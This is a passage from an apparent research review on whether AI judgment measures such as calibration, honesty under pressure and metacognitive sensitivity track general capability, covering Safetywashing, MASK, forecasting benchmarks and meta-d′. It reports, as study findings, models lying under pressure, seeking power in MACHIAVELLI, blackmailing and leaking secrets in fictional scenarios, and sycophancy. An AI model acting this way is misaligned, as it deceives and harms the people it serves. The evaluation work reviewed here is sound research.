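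Developer effort could also produce a factor shared by judgment measures. If one company trained its models both to be calibrated and to resist user pressure, the two measures would correlate across a sample of models from several companies, even if neither skill helped the other. A residual correlation would be stronger evidence that the skills are linked if it also appeared within each developer's models.

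### What this means for a judgment measure

A judgment measure could load on the general factor for at least three reasons. Reasoning ability might improve it directly, for example if a model that can check its own work also knows when to doubt an answer. Newer models might do better because general post-training has improved. Or developers might train for it specifically, with the developers of the most capable models doing so most. These explanations make different predictions about experiments:

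| Why the measure loads | Larger model, same post-training | Newer general post-training, same starting model | Training on judgment alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning ability improves it | Improves | Improves only if ability does | Little change unless ability rises |
| General post-training improves it | Little change | Improves | Uncertain |
| Developers target it | Little change | Little change | Improves, with ability unchanged |

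The last row also covers a measure that fails to load because no developer targets it. Such a measure could respond well to training and still have a loading of zero. If the leading companies started to work on it, the loading would rise without any change in how judgment and ability are related inside a model. A loading estimated on 2024 models may therefore not hold for 2026 models.

Comparing sizes within one model family is the easiest of these tests. In a made-up example, two families have three models each. The older family's models score 1, 2 and 3 on capability, from smallest to largest, and all score 40 on resistance to user pressure. The newer family's models score 4, 5 and 6 on capability, and all score 70 on resistance. Across the six models, capability and resistance correlate at 0.88, which would look like a heavy loading on the general factor. But the larger models in each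 family are no more resistant than the smaller ones, so the correlation comes entirely from something that changed between the families.

Kearns describes a method by Ruan and colleagues that suits this comparison. It fits a separate line relating training compute to capability for each model family, because families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. If the method were applied to judgment, the slope of each line would show the effect of scale, and the gaps between lines would show the effect of what developers did differently. This works only if the models in a family have had the same post-training. If a company has tuned its small models differently, or trained them on the outputs of its large ones, the models differ in more than size.

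Training on judgment alone is a stronger test because the experimenter controls what changes. One could train a model to state its confidence accurately, then test its calibration on unfamiliar questions, its ability and its resistance to pressure. If calibration improved while ability scores stayed the same, that would show that calibration can change independently of ability. If resistance to pressure also improved without being trained, that would be evidence of a shared judgment trait. A correlation across finished models can't provide this evidence.

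Epoch AI proposes a test that doesn't require training a model: finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that was absent from models' training, and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. An obscure kind of judgment might qualify, and a high correlation would favour the deep world. But such a benchmark is hard to identify because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

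Removing the date trend helps less, because ability and post-training have improved over the same years. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark in Zhu's table, tests broad knowledge and penalises wrong answers, so a model that doesn't know an answer scores better by abstaining. After the date correction, it loads at 0.69 on a factor that also covers benchmarks of professional and computer-based work. Release date alone is therefore unlikely to explain why AA-Omniscience scores rise with scores on those benchmarks, although the loading comes from a three-factor solution that Zhu's own rule for the number of factors did not support. The loading also doesn't show whether models score higher on AA-Omniscience because they know more or because they guess less.

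## Correlating a new measure with a capability score

A researcher can see how a new measure relates to general capability by giving each language model a capability score and correlating the measure with that score, without fitting a whole factor model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for dozens of benchmarks presented as measures of safety, to find out which would improve anyway as models became more capable. A developer could present gains on those benchmarks as progress on safety, which is the "safetywashing" of the title. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are out of date, but the method is still the most direct one available.

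### From twelve benchmarks to one score

Ren and colleagues started with 12 ability benchmarks, which cover mathematics, medical exams, science, logic, common sense and general knowledge. They tested 26 chat models and, in a separate analysis, 27 base models, which have had no post-training. They standardised the scores on each benchmark and took the first principal component. A model's capability score is its position on that component:

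capability score = *w*₁ × score on benchmark 1 + … + *w*₁₂ × score on benchmark 12

The *w*s are the weights of the component, which accounts for 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. The chat models' capability scores run from -7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct. The exact weights probably matter little. In the discussion under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the paper, one of the researchers suspects that a plain average of the benchmarks would give very similar results.

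The last step brings in the new measure:

capability correlation = Spearman correlation, across models, between the capability score and the new measure

A Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank and correlates the ranks, so it is 1 whenever both measures put the models in the same order. Using ranks keeps one extreme model from dominating the result. For example, Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat is three points below the next weakest model on the capability score, but only one rank below it. Ren and colleagues scored every measure so that higher means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse.

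The correlation is roughly equivalent to a loading on the general factor. The new measure has no influence on the weights, so it can't inflate its own result the way the judgment measures did in the earlier five-measure example.

### What counts as a high correlation

Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 67.5%, or 0.675 on the usual scale, between pairs of their ability benchmarks in chat models. They consider a safety benchmark not very distinct from general capability if its correlation with capability is similar to this average, and they count any correlation below 0.40 as low.

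The first yardstick is too lenient because it describes how one ability benchmark correlates with another, whereas the capability score pools twelve, which averages out much of what is peculiar to each. If a thirteenth ability benchmark correlated at 0.675 with each of the twelve, it would correlate at about 0.81 with their sum. Two ability benchmarks outside the twelve, the science questions of GPQA and a reading test called QuALITY, correlate with the capability score at 0.78 and 0.89. A measure with a correlation of 0.68 is therefore noticeably less correlated with capability than an ordinary ability benchmark.

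The lower yardstick is more reasonable, since with 26 models a correlation of 0.40 is barely distinguishable from zero.

### Knowing the right answer and acting on it

ETHICS, which asks models to recognise what is morally acceptable in everyday situations, has a capability correlation of 0.82 in chat models. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, has a correlation of 0.81. One would expect correlations this high from another capability benchmark. By contrast, MACHIAVELLI, in which a model plays text adventure games that offer chances to seek power and harm others, has a correlation of -0.50.

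Ren and colleagues suggest that the two benchmarks differ because ETHICS measures knowledge and MACHIAVELLI measures propensity. To find the agreed answer to an ETHICS question, a model has to understand the text, know the relevant norm and pick the matching option, and MMLU requires much the same skills. MACHIAVELLI records what models choose when the wrong action earns a higher reward, which the ETHICS score doesn't measure. A more capable model may understand better which actions are harmful and still take them because they help it do well in the game.

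If this is right, it matters for measuring judgment, because a test can be called a judgment test and still only measure whether models find the right answer. For example, scores on a test of spotting overconfidence in someone else's reasoning would probably follow the general factor, whether or not the models are overconfident themselves.

Ren and colleagues describe the correlation between MACHIAVELLI scores and capability as low, but -0.50 is moderate, and it means that more capable models tend to behave worse. They also note that MACHIAVELLI scores vary little between models. A rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, so the -0.50 may come from models that behave almost identically. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* recommended reporting how much any benchmark's scores vary across models alongside the correlation.

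### Why the distinction is not enough

Ren and colleagues warn against relying on their own distinction. Intuitive distinctions of this kind, they write, should "never be relied upon or taken seriously", especially without empirical testing. Their detailed results bear this out:

| Measure | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, all parts | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| ETHICS, deontology part | 0.46 | 0.39 |
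| TruthfulQA, choosing an answer | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers: true | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers: true and informative | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| BBQ, passage settles the answer | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| BBQ, passage leaves it open | 0.31 | -0.37 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| MACHIAVELLI, utility | -0.48 | -0.50 |
| MACHIAVELLI, violations | 0.08 | -0.53 |
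| WMDP (hazardous knowledge, reversed) | -0.91 | -0.89 |

The deontology part of ETHICS, which is about duties, tests knowledge as much as the other parts do, yet in chat models its correlation with the capability score is just under the cutoff and so counts as "low". Instruction following is the ability test closest to measuring a propensity, but its correlation is well above the cutoff.

TruthfulQA's correlation with capability depends heavily on how answers are scored. When chat models write their own answers and a grader checks only whether they are true, the correlation drops from 0.81 to 0.33. A model can do well on that score by replying that it has no comment. When answers must also be informative, the correlation rises to 0.73. The questions are the same throughout, so someone could make TruthfulQA look either independent of capability or like a capability test by choosing the score.

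BBQ, the test of social bias, is a similar case. Some of its passages contain the answer, so the questions test reading comprehension, and scores on them correlate with capability at 0.77. Other passages don't contain the answer, and the correct response is that one cannot tell. More capable chat models do slightly worse on those (a correlation of -0.37), although both kinds of question are multiple choice and include the correct option.

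A measure that correlates negatively with capability may still test ability rather than propensity. WMDP tests knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and a model gets a better safety score for knowing less, so it is an ability test with the sign reversed. Its correlation with capability is -0.89, and the only stronger correlation in the table is WMDP's own figure for base models.

The two columns also differ on MACHIAVELLI, where more capable base models commit about as many ethical violations as weaker ones, but more capable chat models commit more than weaker ones. Post-training can evidently change how a measure relates to capability, although the two sets of models are not quite the same.

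Ren and colleagues also ran their test on some measures closer to judgment. Whether calibration follows capability depends on the metric. Sycophancy is worse in more capable models, and human preference ratings mostly follow capability.

### Tests on newer models

No exact repetition of the procedure on models from 2025 or 2026 seems to have appeared. Three later studies cover parts of it.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures both knowledge and propensity. It tests whether a model's beliefs are accurate and, separately, whether the model contradicts those beliefs under pressure to lie. Across 27 models from five families, training compute correlates at 0.87 with accuracy and at -0.60 with honesty. Compute isn't a capability score, but it is a close substitute, since the two correlate at 0.97 in the base models that Ren and colleagues tested. The MASK result is probably the cleanest support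 for the distinction between knowledge and propensity, because both scores come from the same models and benchmark.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 language models, from Llama 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, on 56 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared two ways of predicting held-back answers, rather than using a capability score. One gives each language model a single trait for both benchmarks, and the other gives it a separate trait for each. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate traits should predict better.

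| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two ability benchmarks of the same kind | 0.012 |
| An ethics benchmark and an ability benchmark | 0.012 |
| A refusal benchmark and an over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

This test distinguishes ethics benchmarks from ability benchmarks no better than it distinguishes similar ability benchmarks from one another. That agrees with the older result for ETHICS, one of the two ethics benchmarks here. TruthfulQA, which Desai and colleagues classify as a knowledge test, also shows little sign of measuring a separate trait, since allowing separate traits within the knowledge group improves prediction by only 0.002. The main findings held when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

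The study is less useful for studying propensities. Its "unsafe behavior" benchmarks correlate negatively with ability, but they mix a knowledge test (WMDP) with a sycophancy test and a set of questions about advanced AI risks.

Desai and colleagues also raise test format as another possible explanation for the contrast between knowledge and propensity. Model rankings are more similar across benchmarks with the same format, and in their regression shared format predicts this similarity better than shared subject matter (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). For instance, a multiple-choice test of refusal groups with other multiple-choice tests, not with refusal tests in which models write freely and another language model grades them. Knowledge tests are often multiple choice, so some of their correlation with capability may come from the format. But format can't fully explain the contrast, since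 the two versions of BBQ have the same format.

The third study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), is about agents. It tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, with MMLU and GPQA as the capability measures. In R-Judge, models judge whether a stored record of an agent's actions is unsafe, so it tests recognition. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, correlates at 0.71 with MMLU. The success rate on safe records alone correlates at only 0.16, so the result again depends on the choice of score. The study also measured behaviour. How often models avoid blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios correlates at -0.44 with the combined MMLU and GPQA score, and how well they resist jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round their refusals) correlates at 0.08.

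### What the correlation leaves open

A measure's correlation with capability can change a great deal with a different sample of models. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the success rate on safe R-Judge records correlated at 0.85 with MMLU in the first nine models and at 0.16 in twenty. When they expanded the sample for the blackmail scenarios from 21 models to 40, the correlation went from -0.44 to -0.16, though the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no real change.

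The 26 chat models in Ren and colleagues' sample are all open models, and eight are different sizes of Qwen-1.5. When the researchers added GPT-4o in a supplementary analysis, it scored clearly above all the others. Current models are therefore well outside the range of models used to calculate the correlations. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* mentions that one correlation had already changed, as TruthfulQA appeared to be less correlated with scale among weaker models than it later became.

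A commenter on the post objected that developer effort could explain the correlations, because more capable models may also have had more safety training. If developers removed dangerous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation would turn from negative to positive without any change to the benchmark. Someone could also lower a correlation on purpose by picking models with a lot of safety training.

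The researcher who replied largely agreed, writing that correlations don't show an "intrinsic or causal connection" and that they depend on the choice of both models and ability benchmarks. The paper doesn't claim that the correlations will persist in more capable models. The researcher defended them as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will remain as models scale up, and suggested calculating them within one class of models, or even one family.

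The commenter's WMDP scenario has partly come true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions that Desai and colleagues asked it, and they scored refusals as wrong answers. A very capable model therefore looks ignorant of hazardous subjects because of how its developer trained it. Enough models like this would weaken WMDP's negative correlation with capability and eventually reverse it.

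Wang and colleagues provide some data relevant to the suggestion to look within families. Among the six organisations with at least four models each, the within-organisation correlation between capability and safety varies in sign and averages -0.14 for the blackmail scenarios and 0.26 for jailbreaks. After adjustment for capability, the models' safety ranks still differ considerably between organisations. This would be expected if safety depends more on developers' choices than on capability, but there are too few models per organisation to establish that.

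The method also can't detect a separate dimension, because it tests one measure at a time and ignores the residual correlations between judgment measures. Ren and colleagues take a low correlation as a sign that a benchmark measures something distinct from capability, but a low correlation, like a low loading, may only reflect noise.

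## Calibration: why the choice of metric decides the answer

Ren and colleagues measured the same models' calibration with two metrics. The Brier score tracked accuracy almost perfectly, while calibration error barely tracked it. Most of this difference comes from how the two metrics are calculated.

### Two formulas and how they are related

Both metrics start from a list of answers. Each answer has a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the two:

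Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)²

Calibration error compares groups of answers instead of single ones. If *q* is the share of right answers among those with confidence *c*, then

root-mean-square calibration error = √(average of (*q* − *c*)²)

where each group counts in proportion to its size. Lower is better on both metrics. Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so in practice analysts sort them into bins, for example one for every ten percentage points. Many papers report expected calibration error instead, which averages the absolute gaps between *q* and *c* without squaring them.

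A little algebra connects the two metrics. In a group with confidence *c*, each right answer contributes (1 − *c*)² to the Brier score and each wrong one contributes *c*², so the group's average is *q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*². Multiplying this out and rearranging gives (*q* − *c*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Over all the groups, then:

Brier score = average of (*q* − *c*)² + average of *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part, the calibration term, is the calibration error squared. The second, the refinement term, is largest (0.25) when half the answers in every group are right, and it shrinks as the share of right answers in each group approaches 0 or 1.

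Suppose Model A gets 60% of its answers right and always states 60% confidence, while Model B gets 90% right and always states 100%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.01 |
| Refinement term | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Model B has the better Brier score and the worse calibration error. Its overconfidence adds only 0.01 to its Brier score, because the gap of 0.10 enters as a square, whereas its higher accuracy takes off 0.15. If accuracy varies by tens of percentage points across a set of models, ranking them by Brier score will come close to ranking them by accuracy. (On very hard tests the relation can reverse. A model that gets 10% right and always states 10% has a Brier score of 0.09, which is better than Model A's.)

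The refinement term also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If Model A stated 90% on half its answers and 30% on the other half, and was right at those rates, its accuracy would still be 60% and its calibration error still 0, but its Brier score would improve, falling to 0.15. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero but doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

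### The 2024 result on MMLU

Ren and colleagues calculated both metrics on MMLU and correlated each with accuracy. A positive correlation means that more accurate models tend to have better calibration scores.

| Metric | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.955 | 0.986 |
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.201 | 0.025 |

These correlations are with accuracy on the same MMLU questions, not with the capability score that Ren and colleagues used for most other measures. The same lucky and unlucky answers therefore affect both of the measures being correlated. MMLU is one of the 12 benchmarks behind the capability score, so the Brier score would probably correlate highly with that score too, but Ren and colleagues don't report that correlation.

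Image classifiers show the same contrast, with correlations of 0.985 for the Brier score and 0.152 for calibration error. This supports the explanation based on the formulas, since image classifiers have little else in common with chat models. Ren and colleagues conclude that the Brier score is fair for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, but that across models it mostly reflects accuracy, so they recommend calibration error instead.

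The Brier result is solid, but the low correlation of 0.20 for calibration error is much less certain. With 26 chat models, its 95% interval runs from about -0.2 to 0.55, which is compatible with either no relation or a moderate one.

### Where the confidence comes from

A calibration score also depends on how the researcher obtains the model's confidence. The researcher can read the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, such as the letters A to D. These are finely graded, but many commercial developers don't expose them. The researcher can also ask the model to state a percentage, which works with any model. A third method is to ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree, which takes several times as much computation.

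The confidence percentages that models state are crude and may bear little relation to the information inside the model. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, cites a finding that more than 78% of the confidences models state on a scale from 0 to 100 fall on three round numbers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activations contain a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the one behind the stated confidence. In the same paper, steering the stated confidence to match the internal signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Much of the error in stated confidence may therefore come from how models report their confidence, which a developer could correct without making the model more capable.

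Post-training appears to make answer probabilities less well calibrated. In the MMLU data, calibration error was on average 11.5 percentage points higher in chat models than in base models. One possible cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common stage of post-training that adjusts a model towards answers people prefer. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how models assess their own performance, lists it among the likely causes of overconfidence. But according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), models with this training can state percentage confidences that are more reliable than their underlying answer probabilities.

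"Calibration" may refer to at least three different measurements, and post-training can move them in different directions. A study that used answer probabilities for open models and stated percentages for commercial ones could find a difference between the two groups that is unrelated to capability.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both metrics for 15 newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and gave a confidence percentage for each answer. A quarter of the questions test spatial reasoning, a quarter test precise calculation, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest are about facts that a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

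ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration "diverge substantially", partly because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, does not have the best Brier score. That is thin evidence, as Gemini and the top model, Claude Opus 4.6, both score 0.103 and their scores vary by about 0.01 from run to run. Across all 15 models in the published table, the rank correlation with accuracy is 0.91 for the Brier score and 0.81 for expected calibration error. The first figure agrees with the 2024 result, but the second is far above 0.20.

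Dividing a Brier score by accuracy × (1 − accuracy) partly corrects it for accuracy. The divisor is the score a model would get if it always stated its own overall accuracy as its confidence. Forecasting researchers use a similar correction, the Brier skill score, which *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) defines as the improvement over always predicting the base rate. Applied to the 15 models, the correction lowers the correlation with accuracy from 0.91 to 0.69. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview drops from second place to seventh, and the small GPT-5 Nano rises from sixth to second.

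Two real models in the data differ in the same way as Models A and B. Claude Opus 4.5 is more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (74.5% against 70.8%) and has the better Brier score (0.149 against 0.183), but its calibration error is worse (0.141 against 0.110).

Small differences in calibration error mean little on a test of this size. With 200 questions spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected calibration error of about 0.07, because the share of correct answers in a bin of 20 questions varies by chance. Seven of the 15 models score between 0.067 and 0.091, so their order could easily be due to chance. The correlation of 0.81 depends mostly on the weaker models. Three of the 15 entries are the same GPT-5 model at different reasoning settings.

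A larger set of results shows the same pattern. Scale Labs' public leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, the test of very hard questions described earlier, lists accuracy and root-mean-square calibration error for 53 models. The test has 2,500 questions, and models state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. More accurate models tend to have lower calibration error, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

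Most of that correlation, however, may reflect accuracy and not any change in how models judge their own answers. If a model is overconfident throughout, its calibration error is roughly its average confidence minus its accuracy. Two models that both state 85% on everything will differ in calibration error by exactly the difference in their accuracy. Splitting the leaderboard in half suggests that something close to this is going on:

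| | Average accuracy | Average calibration error | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 most accurate models | 29% | 51 | 80 |
| 27 least accurate models | 7% | 79 | 86 |

Adding accuracy and calibration error gives a rough, slightly high estimate of the confidence that the models state. This estimate is only about 6 points lower in the more accurate half of the models. Calibration error is 28 points lower in that half, and the difference in accuracy accounts for 22 of those points.

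This weakens the case that calibration error is independent of accuracy. The decomposition removes the refinement term but leaves *q*, a measure of accuracy, inside the calibration term. Calibration error can be independent of accuracy only if models lower their confidence when questions get harder, and on this exam many of them lower it far too little.

Most questions made it into the exam only if several leading models of the time got them wrong. This selection was bound to make those models look overconfident. Later models were not used to filter the questions, so part of the apparent improvement in calibration may come from the selection.

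Still, accuracy doesn't fully determine calibration error. Two models near the top of the leaderboard have accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4% but calibration errors of 20 and 51. Further down, a model with 20% accuracy has an error of 34 and one with 22% has an error of 72. With 2,500 questions, these gaps are much too large to be chance, so models of similar ability do differ in how much confidence they state. Any propensity separate from capability would be in these differences.

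### Forecasting scores mix several things

Forecasting benchmarks seem like natural tests of judgment, since a forecaster has to put a probability on something nobody knows yet. They usually report Brier scores, where lower is better. In the original results of *ForecastBench* (2024), which asks models about real future events, the Brier score correlated at -0.68 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The models that users preferred therefore tended to forecast better. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports that, across 23 models, forecasting performance on ForecastBench correlates at 0.68 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks.

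Unlike the MMLU figures, this is a correlation with a capability score from other tests. But a better Brier score could come from knowing more about the subject, from telling likely events from unlikely ones, or from stating probabilities that match how often events happen. Only the last of these is calibration. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) separates them with a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

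Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability here means the calibration term, not the reliability of a test. Resolution measures how far the forecasts sort events into groups with different outcome rates. Uncertainty depends only on the events and is highest when half of them happen. The refinement term is uncertainty minus resolution.

Brier scores are not comparable across different sets of questions, because the uncertainty term depends on the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* gives 0.15 to 0.20 as typical for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, while *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 0.096 for superforecasters on another benchmark. Differences in the questions alone could produce that gap.

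Lee and colleagues tried to test forecasting without differences in models' knowledge of current events. They ran games of Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, stopped each one at turn 60, and gave models a written report on its state. The models then put probabilities on statements about later turns, for example that a civilisation would have more than 25 cities by turn 240. Across 31 models, forecasting performance correlates at 0.48 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The correlation is 0.63 for the nearest of the seven time horizons, falls to 0.29 for the fifth, and rises to 0.56 for the last.

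These scores reflect a good deal of miscalibration. The nine models that Lee and colleagues examined more closely have average Brier scores from 0.220 (GPT-5.1) to 0.313 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The refinement term can't exceed 0.25, so a score of 0.313 implies a calibration term of at least 0.063, or a root-mean-square calibration error of at least 0.25.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse the sign of the correlation. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) used the same simulated worlds but also asked for range forecasts, in which the model named the values that the outcome would fall below with probabilities of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. They scored these with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. At the longest horizon, this score correlates at -0.42 with the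 Epoch Capabilities Index across 28 models (95% interval -0.72 to -0.02), so more capable models tend to do worse. Brier scores on yes-or-no questions about the same worlds correlate at +0.45. The sign also reversed when Merrill and colleagues calculated Brier scores from the range forecasts, so the question format doesn't explain the difference.

The problem is at the upper end of the ranges. More capable models detect exponential growth and project it further, so when the growth ends, their 90% values are far above the outcome. The correlation is -0.62 in simulated epidemics that grow exponentially and then collapse, but +0.61 in series that grow linearly and then drop. Real data on COVID-19, house prices before the 2008 crash and hyperinflation give correlations between -0.54 and -0.67. In one forecast of Brazilian inflation, Claude Opus 4.6's answer included the possibility that a currency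 reform could stop the rise, but its middle estimate was still about seven million times too high.

A Brier score can't reflect an error of that size, because its worst value on a single question is 1, however far off the forecast was. The continuous score has no such limit, so a few enormous misses can dominate a model's average. The negative correlations therefore show that more capable models make worse extreme errors on this kind of series, not that they are worse calibrated in general. On measles data, the correlation is +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and -0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead.

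Merrill and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each with and without post-training, so the effects of size and post-training can be separated. On the simulated epidemics, the larger models made worse forecasts, post-training made them worse again, and the two effects compounded. Because all the models come from one family, differences between companies can't explain this result, but it doesn't show that scale harms calibration elsewhere.

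### Choosing a calibration measure for a factor analysis

A raw Brier score is unsuitable as a measure of judgment because it includes accuracy. On most tests it would load heavily on the general factor, and an analyst could report that judgment follows capability after mostly measuring capability a second time. Forecasting scores have the same problem, and they also depend on knowledge of the world. Two such scores would correlate for reasons unrelated to calibration.

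Calibration error is the better candidate, but the results from Humanity's Last Exam show that it needs a correction for accuracy too. One solution is to give stronger models harder questions, so that every model gets about the same share right, say 60%. A model that states 85% confidence on average would then be overconfident by 25 points, whatever its ability. The researcher would have to use separate questions to set the difficulty, because selecting questions that a model had already got wrong would make it look overconfident, as happened with the exam. An easier solution is to compare calibration error among models with similar accuracy on the test, though that discards much of the data.

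All the models should also report confidence in the same way, and the test should have enough questions that chance gaps between confidence and accuracy within each bin don't hide the differences between models. Even then, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly could get a perfect calibration score by stating 60% confidence every time. Calibration error therefore has to be paired with a measure of whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

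None of the published correlations meets these conditions. The 0.20 from 2024 is too imprecise to show that calibration is independent of capability, and accuracy inflates the 0.81 and 0.86 from newer models by an unknown amount. More capable models tend to have lower calibration error on hard questions, but most of that difference could arise without any improvement in how they judge their own answers.

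## Whether models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It can be perfect even when calibration is terrible. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. The 99% is far too high, but anyone who knows the pattern can pick out every mistake.

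The simplest measure is the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. General overconfidence doesn't affect the AUC, because only the order of the confidence values matters. Accuracy does affect the AUC, though less obviously than it affects a Brier score.

### Signal detection and meta-d′

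Suppose a model has to say whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, assumes that each sentence gives the model a single number as evidence. Positive sentences tend to give higher numbers than negative ones, but the two bell curves overlap. The model answers "positive" whenever the number is above some threshold. Its first-order sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

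d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes -1. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of 2. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d′ the same.

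Confidence is a second judgment on the same evidence. An ideal observer is more confident the further the number lies from the threshold. When the curves are far apart, evidence rarely lands far on the wrong side, so the few wrong answers come with low confidence and most right answers with high confidence. The AUC therefore rises with accuracy even if every model uses its evidence perfectly (the figures assume a threshold midway between the curves):

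| d′ | Accuracy | AUC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. If a model's d′ is 2 but its ratings look like those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5, its meta-d′ is 1.5 and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers.

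Servajean and Servajean calculated the ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks: judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, whether it comes from speech or writing, and whether someone has deleted a "the" from it. Each model judged 10,000 to 20,000 sentences per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the AUC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. In one comparison, Mistral had a lower AUC but a higher ratio when telling speech from writing than DeepSeek had when telling positive sentences from negative ones.

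GPT-5 was the best at spotting the missing word, with a d′ more than twice that of either rival, but its lead in the ratio on that task was too uncertain to count as a practical difference. This hints that models don't necessarily use evidence more efficiently as their ability grows, but three models are too few to establish it. Servajean and Servajean also note that recent work has questioned whether the ratio is fully independent of d′. The ratio also depends on how researchers ask for confidence. Liu and colleagues report in *Rescaling confidence* (2026) that models had better ratios when they rated their confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100.

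Open questions are a bigger obstacle, because they don't offer two fixed options. To calculate the ratio anyway, an analyst has to treat "right" and "wrong" as the two options, so d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of confidence against correctness. This forces the ratio close to 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli used the ratio this way in an early version of his signal-detection study and later dropped it for that reason.

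Comparing models with similar accuracy also avoids the problem. *System Switch* (2026) includes five models that got 54% to 60% of the same 600 questions right. Their AUCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, and the two most accurate models had the two lowest AUCs. Models with nearly the same accuracy can evidently differ a great deal in sensitivity.

### Keeping and withdrawing answers

The largest claim about sensitivity and capability comes from a set of tests built by one independent researcher. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 524 items to 20 recent models. In five of the six tasks, the model answers a question and then says whether it wants to keep or withdraw the answer. The questions cover invented words, true-or-false claims, implied meaning, ambiguous passages, and comparisons such as whether 0.000999 is larger than 0.00100. The main measure is the withdrawal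 gap:

withdrawal gap = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

A model that withdraws 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has a gap of 40 points. A model that withdraws all of its answers or none of them has a gap of zero.

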